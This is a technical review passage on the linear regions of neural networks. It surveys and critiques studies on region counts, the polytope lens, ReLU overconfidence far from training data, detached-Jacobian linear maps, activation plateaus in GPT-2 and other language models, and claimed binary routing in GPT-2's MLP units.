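Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, tracked region counts in networks with two inputs, whose regions are easy to map in full. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units for 50,000 epochs on random points with random labels. It started with about 1,150 regions and ended with 2,455 when trained on 200 points and 4,212 when trained on 500. With more points the final count fell, to 1,953 for 2,000 points, 605 for 5,000 and 35 for 10,000. Accuracy also dropped with 2,000 points or more. A network that cannot memorise random labels can do little better than predict even odds everywhere, which takes only one region.

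On data with a regular structure, the same kind of network gained regions. With 64 units per layer, the count rose over 100 epochs from 4,112 to 7,082 on two interlocking crescents, and from 4,113 to 8,579 on a five-class dataset. These increases agree with Hanin and Rolnick's finding that training changes the count by a small factor. The fall from 1,150 to 35 shows that a network can also lose nearly all its regions when it fails to fit the data.

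A network's linear regions depend on how it trains as well as on its training data. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared classifiers trained on labels with self-supervised networks, which learn without them. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, train a network to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of an image and dissimilar vectors for different images. Self-distillation methods, such as SimSiam and BYOL, use only the pairs made from the same image. Muthivhi and van Zyl counted regions in a plane through three images from different classes, using MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Nobody has independently replicated the preprint's results.

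| Method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
| BYOL | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

The self-supervised networks had fewer regions than the classifier on both datasets. Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that region counts can indicate the quality of what a network has learned, but the results in the table give limited support for this. On both datasets, MoCo had at least twice as many regions as SimCLR and was less accurate. SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same number of regions on MNIST, but their accuracy differed by 11 percentage points. Muthivhi and van Zyl also conclude that contrastive methods produce more regions than self-distillation, but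 SimCLR, a contrastive method, had the fewest regions of any network on FashionMNIST.

Their clearest result concerns collapse, a failure in which a self-supervised network gives nearly the same vector for every image. They caused it deliberately by removing a part of SimSiam that normally prevents it. By about step 150, only about 5% of the initial regions remained. The spread of the output vectors, a common warning sign, began to decline steadily only at step 400.

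None of these counts compares the input space near the data with the input space far from it. A plane through three digits is only loosely near the data, since almost every point on it is a blend that nobody would recognise as a digit.

### The polytope lens

Counting linear regions does not reveal what a network does in each one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed that regions could help explain what a network has learned. In a ReLU network, lengthening a hidden vector can switch later units on or off. When Black and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier changed its answer to cheetah. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature, such as the presence of a dog, corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space, and that a longer vector in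 that direction means more of the feature. But a direction keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths, which the theory of features as directions does not specify.

Black and colleagues divide a hidden layer's activation space into regions according to which units in the later layers are on. Crossing one boundary switches one unit, which changes the affine function only by that unit's contribution, so neighbouring regions usually compute similar functions. They suggest that a feature is a group of such neighbouring regions. They tested three predictions on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and on GPT-2 small. Treating GPT-2's GELU units as either on or off is only an approximation.

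One prediction is that a direction with several unrelated meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. Black and colleagues clustered activations from both networks, using text from the Pile, a large public corpus, for GPT-2. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering GPT-2's on/off codes also produced meaningful groups. These results do not favour regions over directions because, as Black and colleagues note, nearby activations should have similar meanings in any network that computes a fairly smooth function. The directions they extracted from the same activations with a standard method also mostly had single meanings.

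Another prediction is that networks place more boundaries between inputs with different meanings. For pairs of images of labelled objects, Black and colleagues counted the units whose on/off state differed and divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. This density was higher for pairs from different classes than for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically very clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. These results are better evidence that training shapes the regions around natural data. However, the study compared natural images only with one another, so it does not show whether boundaries are denser near natural images than elsewhere.

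Black and colleagues' third prediction, the most relevant to natural and unnatural activations, was that region boundaries mark where a feature direction leaves the distribution in which its meaning holds. If so, scaling a hidden activation up or down should change the predicted class where the activation crosses a dense band of boundaries. They found a dense band about halfway between the activation and the origin. When they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed many times. They conclude that boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of a direction's valid range.

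The outer limit could not depend on boundaries alone, because the predicted class can change without any unit switching. The network gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Within one region, each logit is an affine function of the scale α. If one class has logit α and another has a constant logit of 3, the prediction changes at α = 3 even though the ray crosses no boundary there. With K classes, up to K − 1 such changes can occur along a ray inside a single region. Scaling an activation far outside its natural range can therefore change the predicted class even where there are hardly any boundaries.

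The band remains unexplained. It formed a shell around the origin in every direction that Black and colleagues tried, including random ones, but it was absent in untrained networks. They suspect it is related to high-dimensional geometry, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, but that cannot be the whole explanation because the geometry is the same before training. Biases may also contribute. Along the ray αx, a unit in the first layer after the scaled activation switches at α = −b/(w·x). If all biases are zero, scaling never switches a unit in any layer. Untrained networks often have biases at or near zero, so their boundaries would pass through or very close to the origin. Training could create a shell by giving the biases a typical size relative to w·x.

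Even where the predictions hold, the approach is hard to use. There are far too many regions to examine one by one, and a direction that means the same thing everywhere is much easier to work with than one that is valid only locally. Black and colleagues concede that if networks mostly represent features linearly, regions may add little. They also say they do not yet know how to use regions to break a network down into features that people can understand separately.

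### Scaling an input without limit

A ray from the origin eventually stops crossing boundaries between linear regions. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this and shows that the network's confidence in its prediction approaches 100% beyond the last boundary.

Activation regions are convex, so a straight ray that leaves one can never enter it again. The number of regions is finite, so the ray can change region only finitely many times. Beyond some scale, αx stays in a single unbounded region for good. There the logits are αVx + a, for a fixed matrix V and vector a. If v_k is the row of V for class k, the gap between the logits of class k and another class r is

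gap_r = α(v_k − v_r)·x + (a_k − a_r).

Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Each gap then grows in proportion to α. The softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities, gives class k a probability of

1 / (1 + Σ_r e^(−gap_r)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. As the gaps grow, this probability, the network's confidence, tends to 1.

With two classes and a gap equal to α, the confidence is 0.731 at scale 1, 0.993 at scale 5 and 0.99995 at scale 10. The input at scale 10 differs from the input at scale 1 only in length, so it gives no better reason to choose class k. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the effect to larger scales. If the constant is 10, the confidence reaches 0.99995 at scale 100.

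The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region, and it then holds for almost every x, except at exact ties. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition unless its output is constant. The condition can fail in very small networks. In the three-unit example, every unit is off when both inputs are negative, so the output is zero over a quarter of the plane and scaling an input there does not change it.

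Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up images of uniform random noise before a classifier was 99.9% confident. Over 10,000 trials, the median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). Pixel values have a fixed range, so most of the scaled images were not valid, and the theorem does not strictly apply to valid images. Lowering every value above the maximum to the maximum made the images valid, and the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. At a scaling factor of 28, this clipping sets about 96% of the values in a noise image to the maximum, so an SVHN network can be highly confident that an almost entirely white image is a digit.

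Training on noise reduces overconfidence near the data, but the network still becomes overconfident at some scale, as the theorem requires. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, altered them slightly to make the network as confident as possible, and trained it to be unsure about them. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, with no loss of accuracy on real images. The median scale needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For MNIST it rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15, and for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it stayed at 9.9.

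By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond less the further an input is from stored examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data. A piecewise-linear network's high confidence there is therefore a consequence of how its outputs grow, and is not evidence of what it has learned about those inputs.

This argument does not carry over directly to language models. A user cannot multiply a string of tokens by ten, so the scaling has to happen inside the model, where LayerNorm or RMSNorm cancels nearly all of it before each layer. (Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, does not have this effect, because after training it uses fixed statistics and is an affine function.) If an experimenter replaces a residual vector x with αx and increases α, the later layers' contributions become small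 relative to αx. The model normalises the stream again before computing its logits, so the logits approach finite values determined by the direction of x. The resulting confidence can be high or low, but the scaling does not drive it to 1.

The argument still holds within a single MLP layer. If an experimenter replaces the normalised input to a ReLU MLP layer with a vector 100 times its usual length, most of the layer's units settle into a fixed on/off pattern and its output grows roughly in proportion. The oversized output dominates the residual stream, so it largely determines the direction that later layers receive, even though the next normalisation removes the extra length.

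## How far a linear description of a language model extends

A ReLU network is exactly affine within each of the regions that make up its input space. Current language models have no such region, however small. GELU, SiLU, softmax attention and normalisation are real-analytic functions, and so is any network composed of them. A real-analytic function that is affine on a small ball of inputs is affine everywhere, and a language model is not. Using ReLU units would not create such regions, because attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear. A linear description can still be exact at one input or approximately correct near it.

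### Soft regions

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extend the idea of regions to smooth units. They first write a piecewise-linear unit as the largest of several affine functions. A ReLU has two, the pre-activation z and the constant 0, and whichever is larger determines the input's region. This hard choice puts z = 0.01 and z = 10 in the same region, although the first is almost on the boundary.

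The soft version replaces the choice with a probability. Suppose that each affine function a_r·x + b_r has its own Gaussian cluster of inputs centred at a_r, that all the clusters have the same spread, and that the b_r determine how common each cluster is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that x came from cluster r:

p_r = e^(a_r·x + b_r) / Σ_s e^(a_s·x + b_s).

The unit outputs the average of its affine functions, weighted by these probabilities. For the ReLU pair, the probability of "on" is e^z/(e^z + 1) = σ(z), and the average is σ(z)·z + (1 − σ(z))·0 = zσ(z), which is SiLU. A parameter β between 0 and 1 adjusts the sharpness by changing the probability to σ(βz/(1 − β)). Setting β to ½ gives SiLU, and the function approaches ReLU as β approaches 1 and the line z/2 as β approaches 0. GELU also averages z and 0, but the weight on z is Φ(z), which this derivation does not produce.

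If each unit in a layer switches independently with its own probability, the layer's output is an average over every on/off pattern, including patterns no input could produce with ReLU units. In the three-unit example, unit C can never be on alone with ReLU units, but with SiLU units that pattern has a weight of about 7% at the data point (¼, ½). The averaging works for only one layer at a time, because the next layer applies a nonlinear function to the result. The clusters are a mathematical device and not a finding about data, since the model generates a separate input for each unit.

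### A matrix that is exact at one input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, looks for a matrix that reproduces a language model's output at one particular input. Each operation in the model can take the form A(x)·x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself. Golden freezes A(x) at its value for the chosen input x* and lets only the other factor vary:

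- in RMSNorm, the frozen term is the number that divides the vector;
- in a SwiGLU unit, SiLU(w·x)·(v·x), it is the gate SiLU(w·x), and in a plain SiLU unit it is σ(z);
- in attention, it is the set of softmax weights, which leaves a weighted sum of vectors that are linear in the input.

Every operation now multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. The models' linear layers have no biases, so nothing adds a constant, and the whole frozen network is a linear function of the token embeddings. Golden obtains its matrix by differentiation. The "detach" operation in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, treats the frozen terms as constants in the derivative without changing the model's output. The result is a "detached Jacobian", with one matrix J_i⁺ for each token embedding x_i*, and the output is

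y* = Σ_i J_i⁺ x_i*.

The equation holds at x* because the frozen terms have exactly the values the model computed there. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports a relative error of about 10^−6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−3 in 16-bit arithmetic. The later version reports less than 10^−13 in 64-bit arithmetic. Since the error shrinks as precision increases, it is probably just rounding. Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

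This accuracy confirms that the code freezes the right terms, but it isn't evidence that the models are nearly linear, because the construction guarantees the same accuracy for any function of the form A(x)·x. The matrix is also not unique. In a SwiGLU unit, freezing σ(w·x)·(v·x) and letting the remaining factor w·x vary gives a different matrix with the same output at x*. For a single token, even the rank-one matrix y*x*ᵀ/‖x*‖² reproduces y* exactly, though it contains no information about the model beyond that output.

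Golden therefore needs other evidence that the matrices are informative. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' leading singular vectors decode to words from the prompt, such as "bridge", and to plausible next words, such as "most". Golden also computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the activations for unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment has only one example from each of three models. It is also hard to interpret, because a matrix dominated by one singular vector sends almost every input in the same direction, so mixing in its output may do little more than add a fixed vector.

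Golden calls the result pointwise linear rather than piecewise linear. A ReLU network applies the same matrix throughout a region, but the detached Jacobian changes with every input and is exact only at the input for which Golden computed it. Golden says the matrix would be extremely different a short distance away.

### The frozen map and the tangent

A linear description can match a function's value at an input but not its slope there, as a single SiLU unit, xσ(x), shows. At x = 1, the unit outputs 0.731. Holding σ(x) fixed at σ(1) gives the line 0.731x, which has the same value at x = 1. But the unit's true slope is σ(x) + xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is 0.928 at x = 1, so the tangent is 0.731 + 0.928(x − 1).

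| x | SiLU | Frozen map | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.366 | 0.267 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.5 | 1.226 | 1.097 | 1.195 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

At x = 1.5, the frozen map is off by 0.130 and the tangent by 0.031. The frozen map is exact at x = 1 but has the wrong slope there, so it is less accurate than the tangent for nearby inputs. Below about x = 0.45 it is more accurate, but only because it and SiLU both pass through the origin.

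Golden found that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not reproduce a model's output. In this example, the product is 0.928 instead of 0.731. Adding the tangent's constant term, −0.197, gives the exact output at x = 1 too. The difference is even larger for normalisation, where doubling a vector doubles the output of a frozen RMSNorm but hardly changes the output of the real one.

Golden argues that this matters less for language models, because token embeddings are isolated points and nobody needs to know what happens between them. That is a fair defence of using the matrix to describe one prompt, but not of using it to predict how the output would change if a token or an internal activation were different. Such a prediction requires the map to be accurate at a second point.

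### Activation plateaus

Moving an activation and recording the output shows how far a local description holds in practice. For an interim report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), Heimersheim ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After the first block, he rotated the last token's residual vector in a random direction without changing its length, then ran the rest of the model. He measured the effect by the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, a flat stretch that Heimersheim and Mendel call an activation plateau.

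Heimersheim then started from random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, and the output began to change immediately. This control is important because KL divergence has its minimum at the starting point, so it starts out flat in any smooth model. Mahalanobis distance would miss this difference between the random and natural vectors, since both sets have the same average score. Heimersheim concedes that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely off-distribution.

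In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's vector after the first layer with points on a straight line from one natural activation to another. They then measured how far the final-layer vector moved from its original position. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. Typically, the final vector barely moved at first, jumped near the middle of the path, and then barely moved again. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and it was absent in untrained models.

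Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions and suggest that each one groups prompts with similar meanings. Replacing "a cloud of mist" with "a cloud of dust" produced a steady change instead of a jump, which they take to mean that both prompts lie in the same region. However, they divided each curve by its total change, so a steady change could still be large. They found that the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, even when they had nothing else in common, while the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. At such an early layer, the regions may depend on the last token as much as on the meaning.

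### Movement towards natural activations and towards random vectors

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) compared different targets in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They moved each of 1,000 natural activations in GPT-2 small towards a target in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final-layer vector changed fastest. The targets included synthetic activations built with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They built one synthetic version from directions that are active about as often as those in the natural activation, and a second that also matched the angles between the directions.

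| Target | Step of fastest change (mean) | Standard deviation | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another natural activation | 41.11 | 10.40 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, angles matched | 43.48 | 12.79 | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, frequency only | 49.61 | 13.25 | 24.8 |
| Random, same mean and covariance | 52.49 | 10.21 | 26.2 |

Natural and random targets were both about 40 units away on average. The output therefore changed fastest about halfway to another natural activation and about two-thirds of the way to a random vector. The difference is about one standard deviation, so the two sets of results overlap considerably. The synthetic activations with matched angles were almost as effective targets as natural ones, but had weaker plateaus than natural activations when Giglemiani and colleagues used them as starting points.

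Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this kind of comparison. Moving towards a target also subtracts the original activation, and that subtraction may cause much of the effect. They instead added the difference between two unrelated activations at the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, over about 2 million tokens. This changed the output less, and natural activations had almost the same effect as random ones with matched covariance. Random directions without matched covariance had the smallest effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report saying that he was less confident in its results about directions. The plateaus do not depend on this comparison.

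However, the correction changes both the direction of movement and the destination. A path towards a natural activation ends at a natural activation, while adding the difference between two others generally does not lead to one. These experiments therefore do not show whether the direction or the destination causes the output to jump earlier.

### How plateaus form

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the jumps through GPT-2 Large, mainly using example pairs of prompts. The plateaus became flatter with more layers between the change and the measurement. Holding every attention output at its average along the path had little effect, but doing the same to the MLP outputs removed the plateaus. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

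Applying a mild S-shaped curve repeatedly gives the same pattern of two plateaus separated by a steep boundary. If each layer maps a position α between two activations to 3α² − 2α³, a point 30% of the way along moves to 21.6% after one layer, 12.0% after two, 4.0% after three and 0.5% after four. A point at 70% moves towards the other end in the same way. The slope in the middle increases from 1.5 after one layer to about 5 after four.

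Shinkle and Heimersheim also counted how many GELU units changed sign for each unit of distance that an MLP layer's input moved. The count rose at the boundary between plateaus. This could weaken the evidence for a claim by Janiak and colleagues that stable regions are much larger than linear regions. Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign along paths with a single jump, but they compared only the two ends of each path. If most of the gates switched during the jump, their count is weak evidence of how many boundaries between linear regions lie inside a plateau.

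Heimersheim and Mendel explain plateaus as error correction. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions must overlap, and the model has to suppress the resulting noise. A random movement changes many features slightly and so resembles this noise, while a movement along one feature's direction should leave the plateau sooner. A commenter on the original report objects that a model could produce these results without representing more features than it has dimensions, as long as it represents features linearly and predicts well.

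Two works from 2026 test the prediction with contrastive directions, though nobody has independently replicated either. A contrastive direction is the difference between average activations on two matched sets of prompts, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), a research update with preliminary results, reports that moving along these directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than moving along differences between randomly chosen natural activations. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random differences. The models included Gemma 2, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their findings.

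*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint, measures how far an activation must move to leave the plateau along two directions and along mixtures of them. It rescales each direction by its own distance, then fits the curve |u|^p + |v|^p = 1. If p = 2, the curve is a circle, and mixtures leave the plateau at the same distance as the pure directions. In Gemma 2, the mean exponent for contrastive directions was 2.42, which means that an equal mixture must move about 6% further than either direction alone. Three kinds of baseline gave mean exponents of 2.03 to 2.05. Contrastive directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models.

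The fit is also consistent with a linear response. If the effects of two directions partly cancel, a mixture of them has to move further to produce an effect of the same size, even under a linear map. A cosine of −0.11 between the two effects would account for the 6%. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* acknowledges another possible explanation, in which natural activations lie near a low-dimensional manifold and later layers return small off-manifold movements to it. This would also produce plateaus around natural activations, even if the model had no fixed set of feature directions.

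## Routing in GPT-2 measured on natural text

In the preprint *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) recorded which MLP units fired while GPT-2 Small processed 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Unlike the plateau experiments, this study did not alter the activations. Balogh argues that on natural text an MLP layer separates tokens that need nonlinear processing from those for which a linear map would do nearly as well, and calls this binary routing.

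The preprint has a single author, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. However, the preprint includes enough counts to check most of its claims.

### The linear fit and the polynomial fits

For each of the model's 12 MLP layers, Balogh recorded the layer's input x and output y at every token. Least squares then gave the matrix W and vector b for which Wx + b comes closest to y on average. The residual

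δ = y − (Wx + b)

is the part of the output that the linear fit misses, and its length ‖δ‖ is Balogh's measure of how much nonlinear processing a token receives. This measure depends on the text as well as the network. Other text would give a different W and b, so a token could change from "linear" to "nonlinear" without any change in the model. The average length of δ is between 8 and 12 in the first four layers and rises to 44.1 in layer 11, which is the last layer because the numbering starts at zero.

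Balogh next tested whether δ is a smooth function of the input. He took the 10% of tokens with the longest residuals, reduced their inputs to the 50 directions of greatest variance, and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 on 70% of them. He then measured R², the share of variance that the fit explains, on the remaining 30%. R² reaches 0.26 in layer 11, the most nonlinear layer by Balogh's own measure, although the abstract says it never exceeds 0.06 "for highly nonlinear layers". The abstract's limit does hold for layer 9.

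Balogh also clustered layer 9's high-residual tokens by five methods and fitted a separate polynomial to each cluster. The best cluster had an R² of 0.021. The main evidence for routing comes from layer 11, where paragraph breaks were an exception to these poor fits, with a cubic explaining 45% of the variance in their residuals.

A low R² is weak evidence against smoothness. The function sin(20x) is smooth, but no cubic fits it between 0 and π. An MLP layer made of GELU units is also smooth, even if a cubic fits its output poorly. The fits may also have had too little data. A tenth of the 100,000 tokens used for this test is 10,000, and holding out 30% leaves about 7,000 for fitting. A cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients if it includes every product of the variables up to degree three. If it includes only powers of single variables, it cannot represent interactions between them.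 Using 10 variables instead of 50 gave almost the same R², so a shortage of data is not the whole explanation, but 10 variables also leave out much of the input.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) reports that quadratics explain well over 95% of the variance in the outputs of MLPs trained on MNIST. This is compatible with Balogh's result, because the 95% figure is a share of the variance in the whole output, while Balogh's is a share of what remains after a linear fit. If a linear fit explained 90% of the variance and a quadratic explained half of the rest, the quadratic would score 0.95 on the first measure and 0.5 on Balogh's. The quadratics also come from formulas that assume Gaussian inputs, and the paper leaves transformers to future work.

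### One rare unit and seven common ones

To find the units responsible for routing in layer 11, Balogh compared the 25% of tokens with the shortest residuals with the 5% with the longest. A unit counts as firing when its output exceeds 0.1, which requires a pre-activation of about 0.18. Unit N2123 fires on 0.4% of the short-residual tokens and 80.7% of the long-residual tokens. Seven other units, including N2, show the opposite pattern, firing on 75% to 99% of the short-residual tokens and 16% to 26% of the long-residual tokens. Balogh calls these seven "default-ON" or consensus neurons, and N2123 an exception handler.

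The preprint describes N2123 as 93% to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven and calls this "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned weights". Exclusivity here is the share of tokens on which exactly one of the two units fires, out of all tokens on which at least one does. N2123 and N2 both fire on 18,259 tokens, and at least one fires on 429,427, so their exclusivity is 95.7%.

This percentage is high mainly because N2 fires so often. N2 fires on 78.3% of all tokens and N2123 on 11.3%. If they fired independently, both would fire on 8.8% of tokens and at least one on 80.7%, so they would be 89% exclusive. This baseline is higher when the second unit is rarer. A unit that fires on 5% of tokens, independently of N2, would be 95% exclusive with it.

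The roughly 56,500 tokens on which N2123 fires are more informative. N2 also fires on 32% of them, compared with 84% of the tokens on which N2123 does not fire. The other six consensus units each fire on between 15% and 40% of N2123's tokens. The units are clearly related, with a correlation of about −0.4 between N2123 and N2, but N2 fires alongside N2123 too often to be the "else" branch of a hard rule.

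Balogh also claims that individual units are close to binary on most natural tokens, but the firing rates in the same preprint do not support this for the seven consensus units. On average, these units exceed 0.1 on 74.5% of tokens but exceed 1.0 on only 23.4%. So when a unit counts as "on" (above 0.1), its output is between 0.1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. GELU's slope rises from about 0.64 to 1.11 over that range, whereas a ReLU unit that is on always has a slope of 1.

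### The consensus gradient

For the central result, Balogh grouped tokens by how many of the seven consensus units fire. As that number falls, N2123 fires more often and the MLP layer's output vector gets longer. Balogh also removed the layer's output for each group and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the model's average next-token loss.

| Consensus units firing | Share of tokens | N2123 fires | Length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP | Share of total added loss |
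|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 | 32.6% | 7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 31.6% | 7% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 | 26.7% | 8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.1% | 12% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 | 17.6% | 20% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | 14.7% | 26% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% | 16% |

The last column, which is not in the preprint, is the number of tokens at each level multiplied by the average added loss per token (the logarithm of the perplexity ratio).

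The relationship is strong and runs in the same direction at every step. It also appears at all five firing thresholds that Balogh tried, although the range of N2123's firing rate shrinks from 96.4 percentage points at a threshold of 0.01 to 23.0 at a threshold of 1.0. The average output length falls gradually, with no gap between levels to separate the two regimes Balogh describes, a fast path and a slow path. However, averages alone could not reveal two regimes, because that would require the distribution of lengths over individual tokens, which might have one peak or two. In addition, about 22% of N2123's firings occur when at least four of the seven consensus units are on.

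Two controls test whether the pattern could arise by chance. In the first, Balogh drew 1,000 random groups of seven frequently firing units and one rarely firing unit. None matched the 94.3-point range in N2123's firing rate, and the largest range was 53.5 points. Ten groups had a larger ratio between the longest and shortest average outputs than the real group. Average exclusivity was higher than the real group's 95.8% in 220 groups, and Balogh accepts that this suggests exclusivity partly reflects firing rates.

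This control shows that the eight units are unusual, but Balogh selected them from 3,072 because their firing changed most with ‖δ‖. Any eight units selected that way would probably beat random groups. A stricter control would use the same search to select each comparison group, for instance after shuffling the values of ‖δ‖ among the tokens, and then score the chosen units on fresh text. Also, the rare units in the random groups fired on 1% to 10% of tokens, a range that excludes N2123.

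In the second control, Balogh ran the analysis on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. N2123 fired on about 78% of tokens at every consensus level, and the output length did not vary. Training therefore produced the pattern at these unit numbers. Average exclusivity was still 81.7%, which is further evidence that this percentage means little without a baseline.

### Binary and continuous features

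If the decision is binary, replacing each unit's output with 1 or 0 should lose nothing. Balogh trained two classifiers to predict whether a token's residual was in the top 25%, one on binary features and one on the original continuous values. The binary classifier was right 79.2% of the time and the continuous one 78.8%. But a classifier that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time, so both gained only about four points, and the experiment shows that binarising the units preserves a small signal. The continuous values predicted the length of the MLP layer's output much better, with an R² of 0.36 against 0.22 for the binary features.

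These classifiers also used a different set of eight units, chosen by comparing linear tokens with mildly nonlinear ones. N2600 is the only consensus unit in this set, and N2123 is absent. Balogh uses the set to write pseudocode in which particular on/off patterns identify function words, such as "the" and "is", or pronouns. Balogh assigned the grammatical labels by inspecting the tokens and cautions that nobody has validated them.

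### Removing the MLP layer

Removing the MLP layer's output raises perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where no consensus unit fires and by 10.1% on tokens where all seven do. Balogh takes this as causal confirmation that the first group needs the nonlinear computation. But the ablation sets the whole output to zero, including the part that the linear fit would reproduce, so it can't distinguish a need for nonlinearity from a need for the MLP layer. Replacing the output with Wx + b at each consensus level would test this directly. The output is also 2.8 times as long in the first group, so removing it changes the residual stream more.

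The levels with five or more consensus units firing account for 61% of the total added loss, and the level with none accounts for 5%, so the layer's effect on loss is not concentrated where consensus fails.

Balogh nevertheless describes the MLP layer's contribution at full consensus as "noise", because the layer lowers the average probability of the correct token there. Perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, which gives much more weight to tokens with low predicted probability. For example, suppose the MLP layer changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.8 and 0.05. The average falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but perplexity also falls, from 10.5 to 5. This kind of effect would explain why removing the layer's contribution at full consensus raises perplexity by 10.1%.

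Ablating N2123 by setting its output to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus level, and forcing it on at consensus tokens had no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that N2123 is diagnostic, not causal. This conflicts with the preprint's description of N2123 as a unit that "triggers the full nonlinear computation". All 3,072 units compute their outputs for every token, and N2123's firing correlates with a larger combined result.

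### Tokens that can take a linear path

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, ran a test close to the missing one, mainly in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model with 24 layers. Replacing one MLP layer at a time with its linear fit raised perplexity on WikiText-103 by only 1.6% to 2.5% in layers 2 to 15, but by 12.3% in the last layer. Balogh then added a gate, a logistic classifier applied to the MLP layer's input, to choose between the linear fit and the full layer for each token. Depending on the layer, 25% to 56% of tokens could use the linear fit with perplexity rising by less than 1%. The average across layers was 39.9%.

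The gate contributes less to those percentages than it seems to. If replacing a layer for every token raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, replacing it for a random 40% of tokens should raise it by roughly 0.6% to 1%. The gate does better than that in some layers, such as layer 9, where it sent 35% of tokens down the linear path and perplexity fell by 0.10%. But it was barely better than chance at identifying which tokens needed the full layer. Given one token of each kind, it would rank them correctly 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routing still works because the linear fit adds almost no loss for most tokens. In layer 12 the median added loss is 0.003, while the 95th percentile is 0.45.

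Balogh also looked for regions of activation space where tokens consistently need the nonlinearity, using twenty clusters at each of three layers. No cluster was consistently linear or consistently nonlinear. This is hard to reconcile with a clean switch, although the clusters come from GPT-2 Medium and the routing units from GPT-2 Small.

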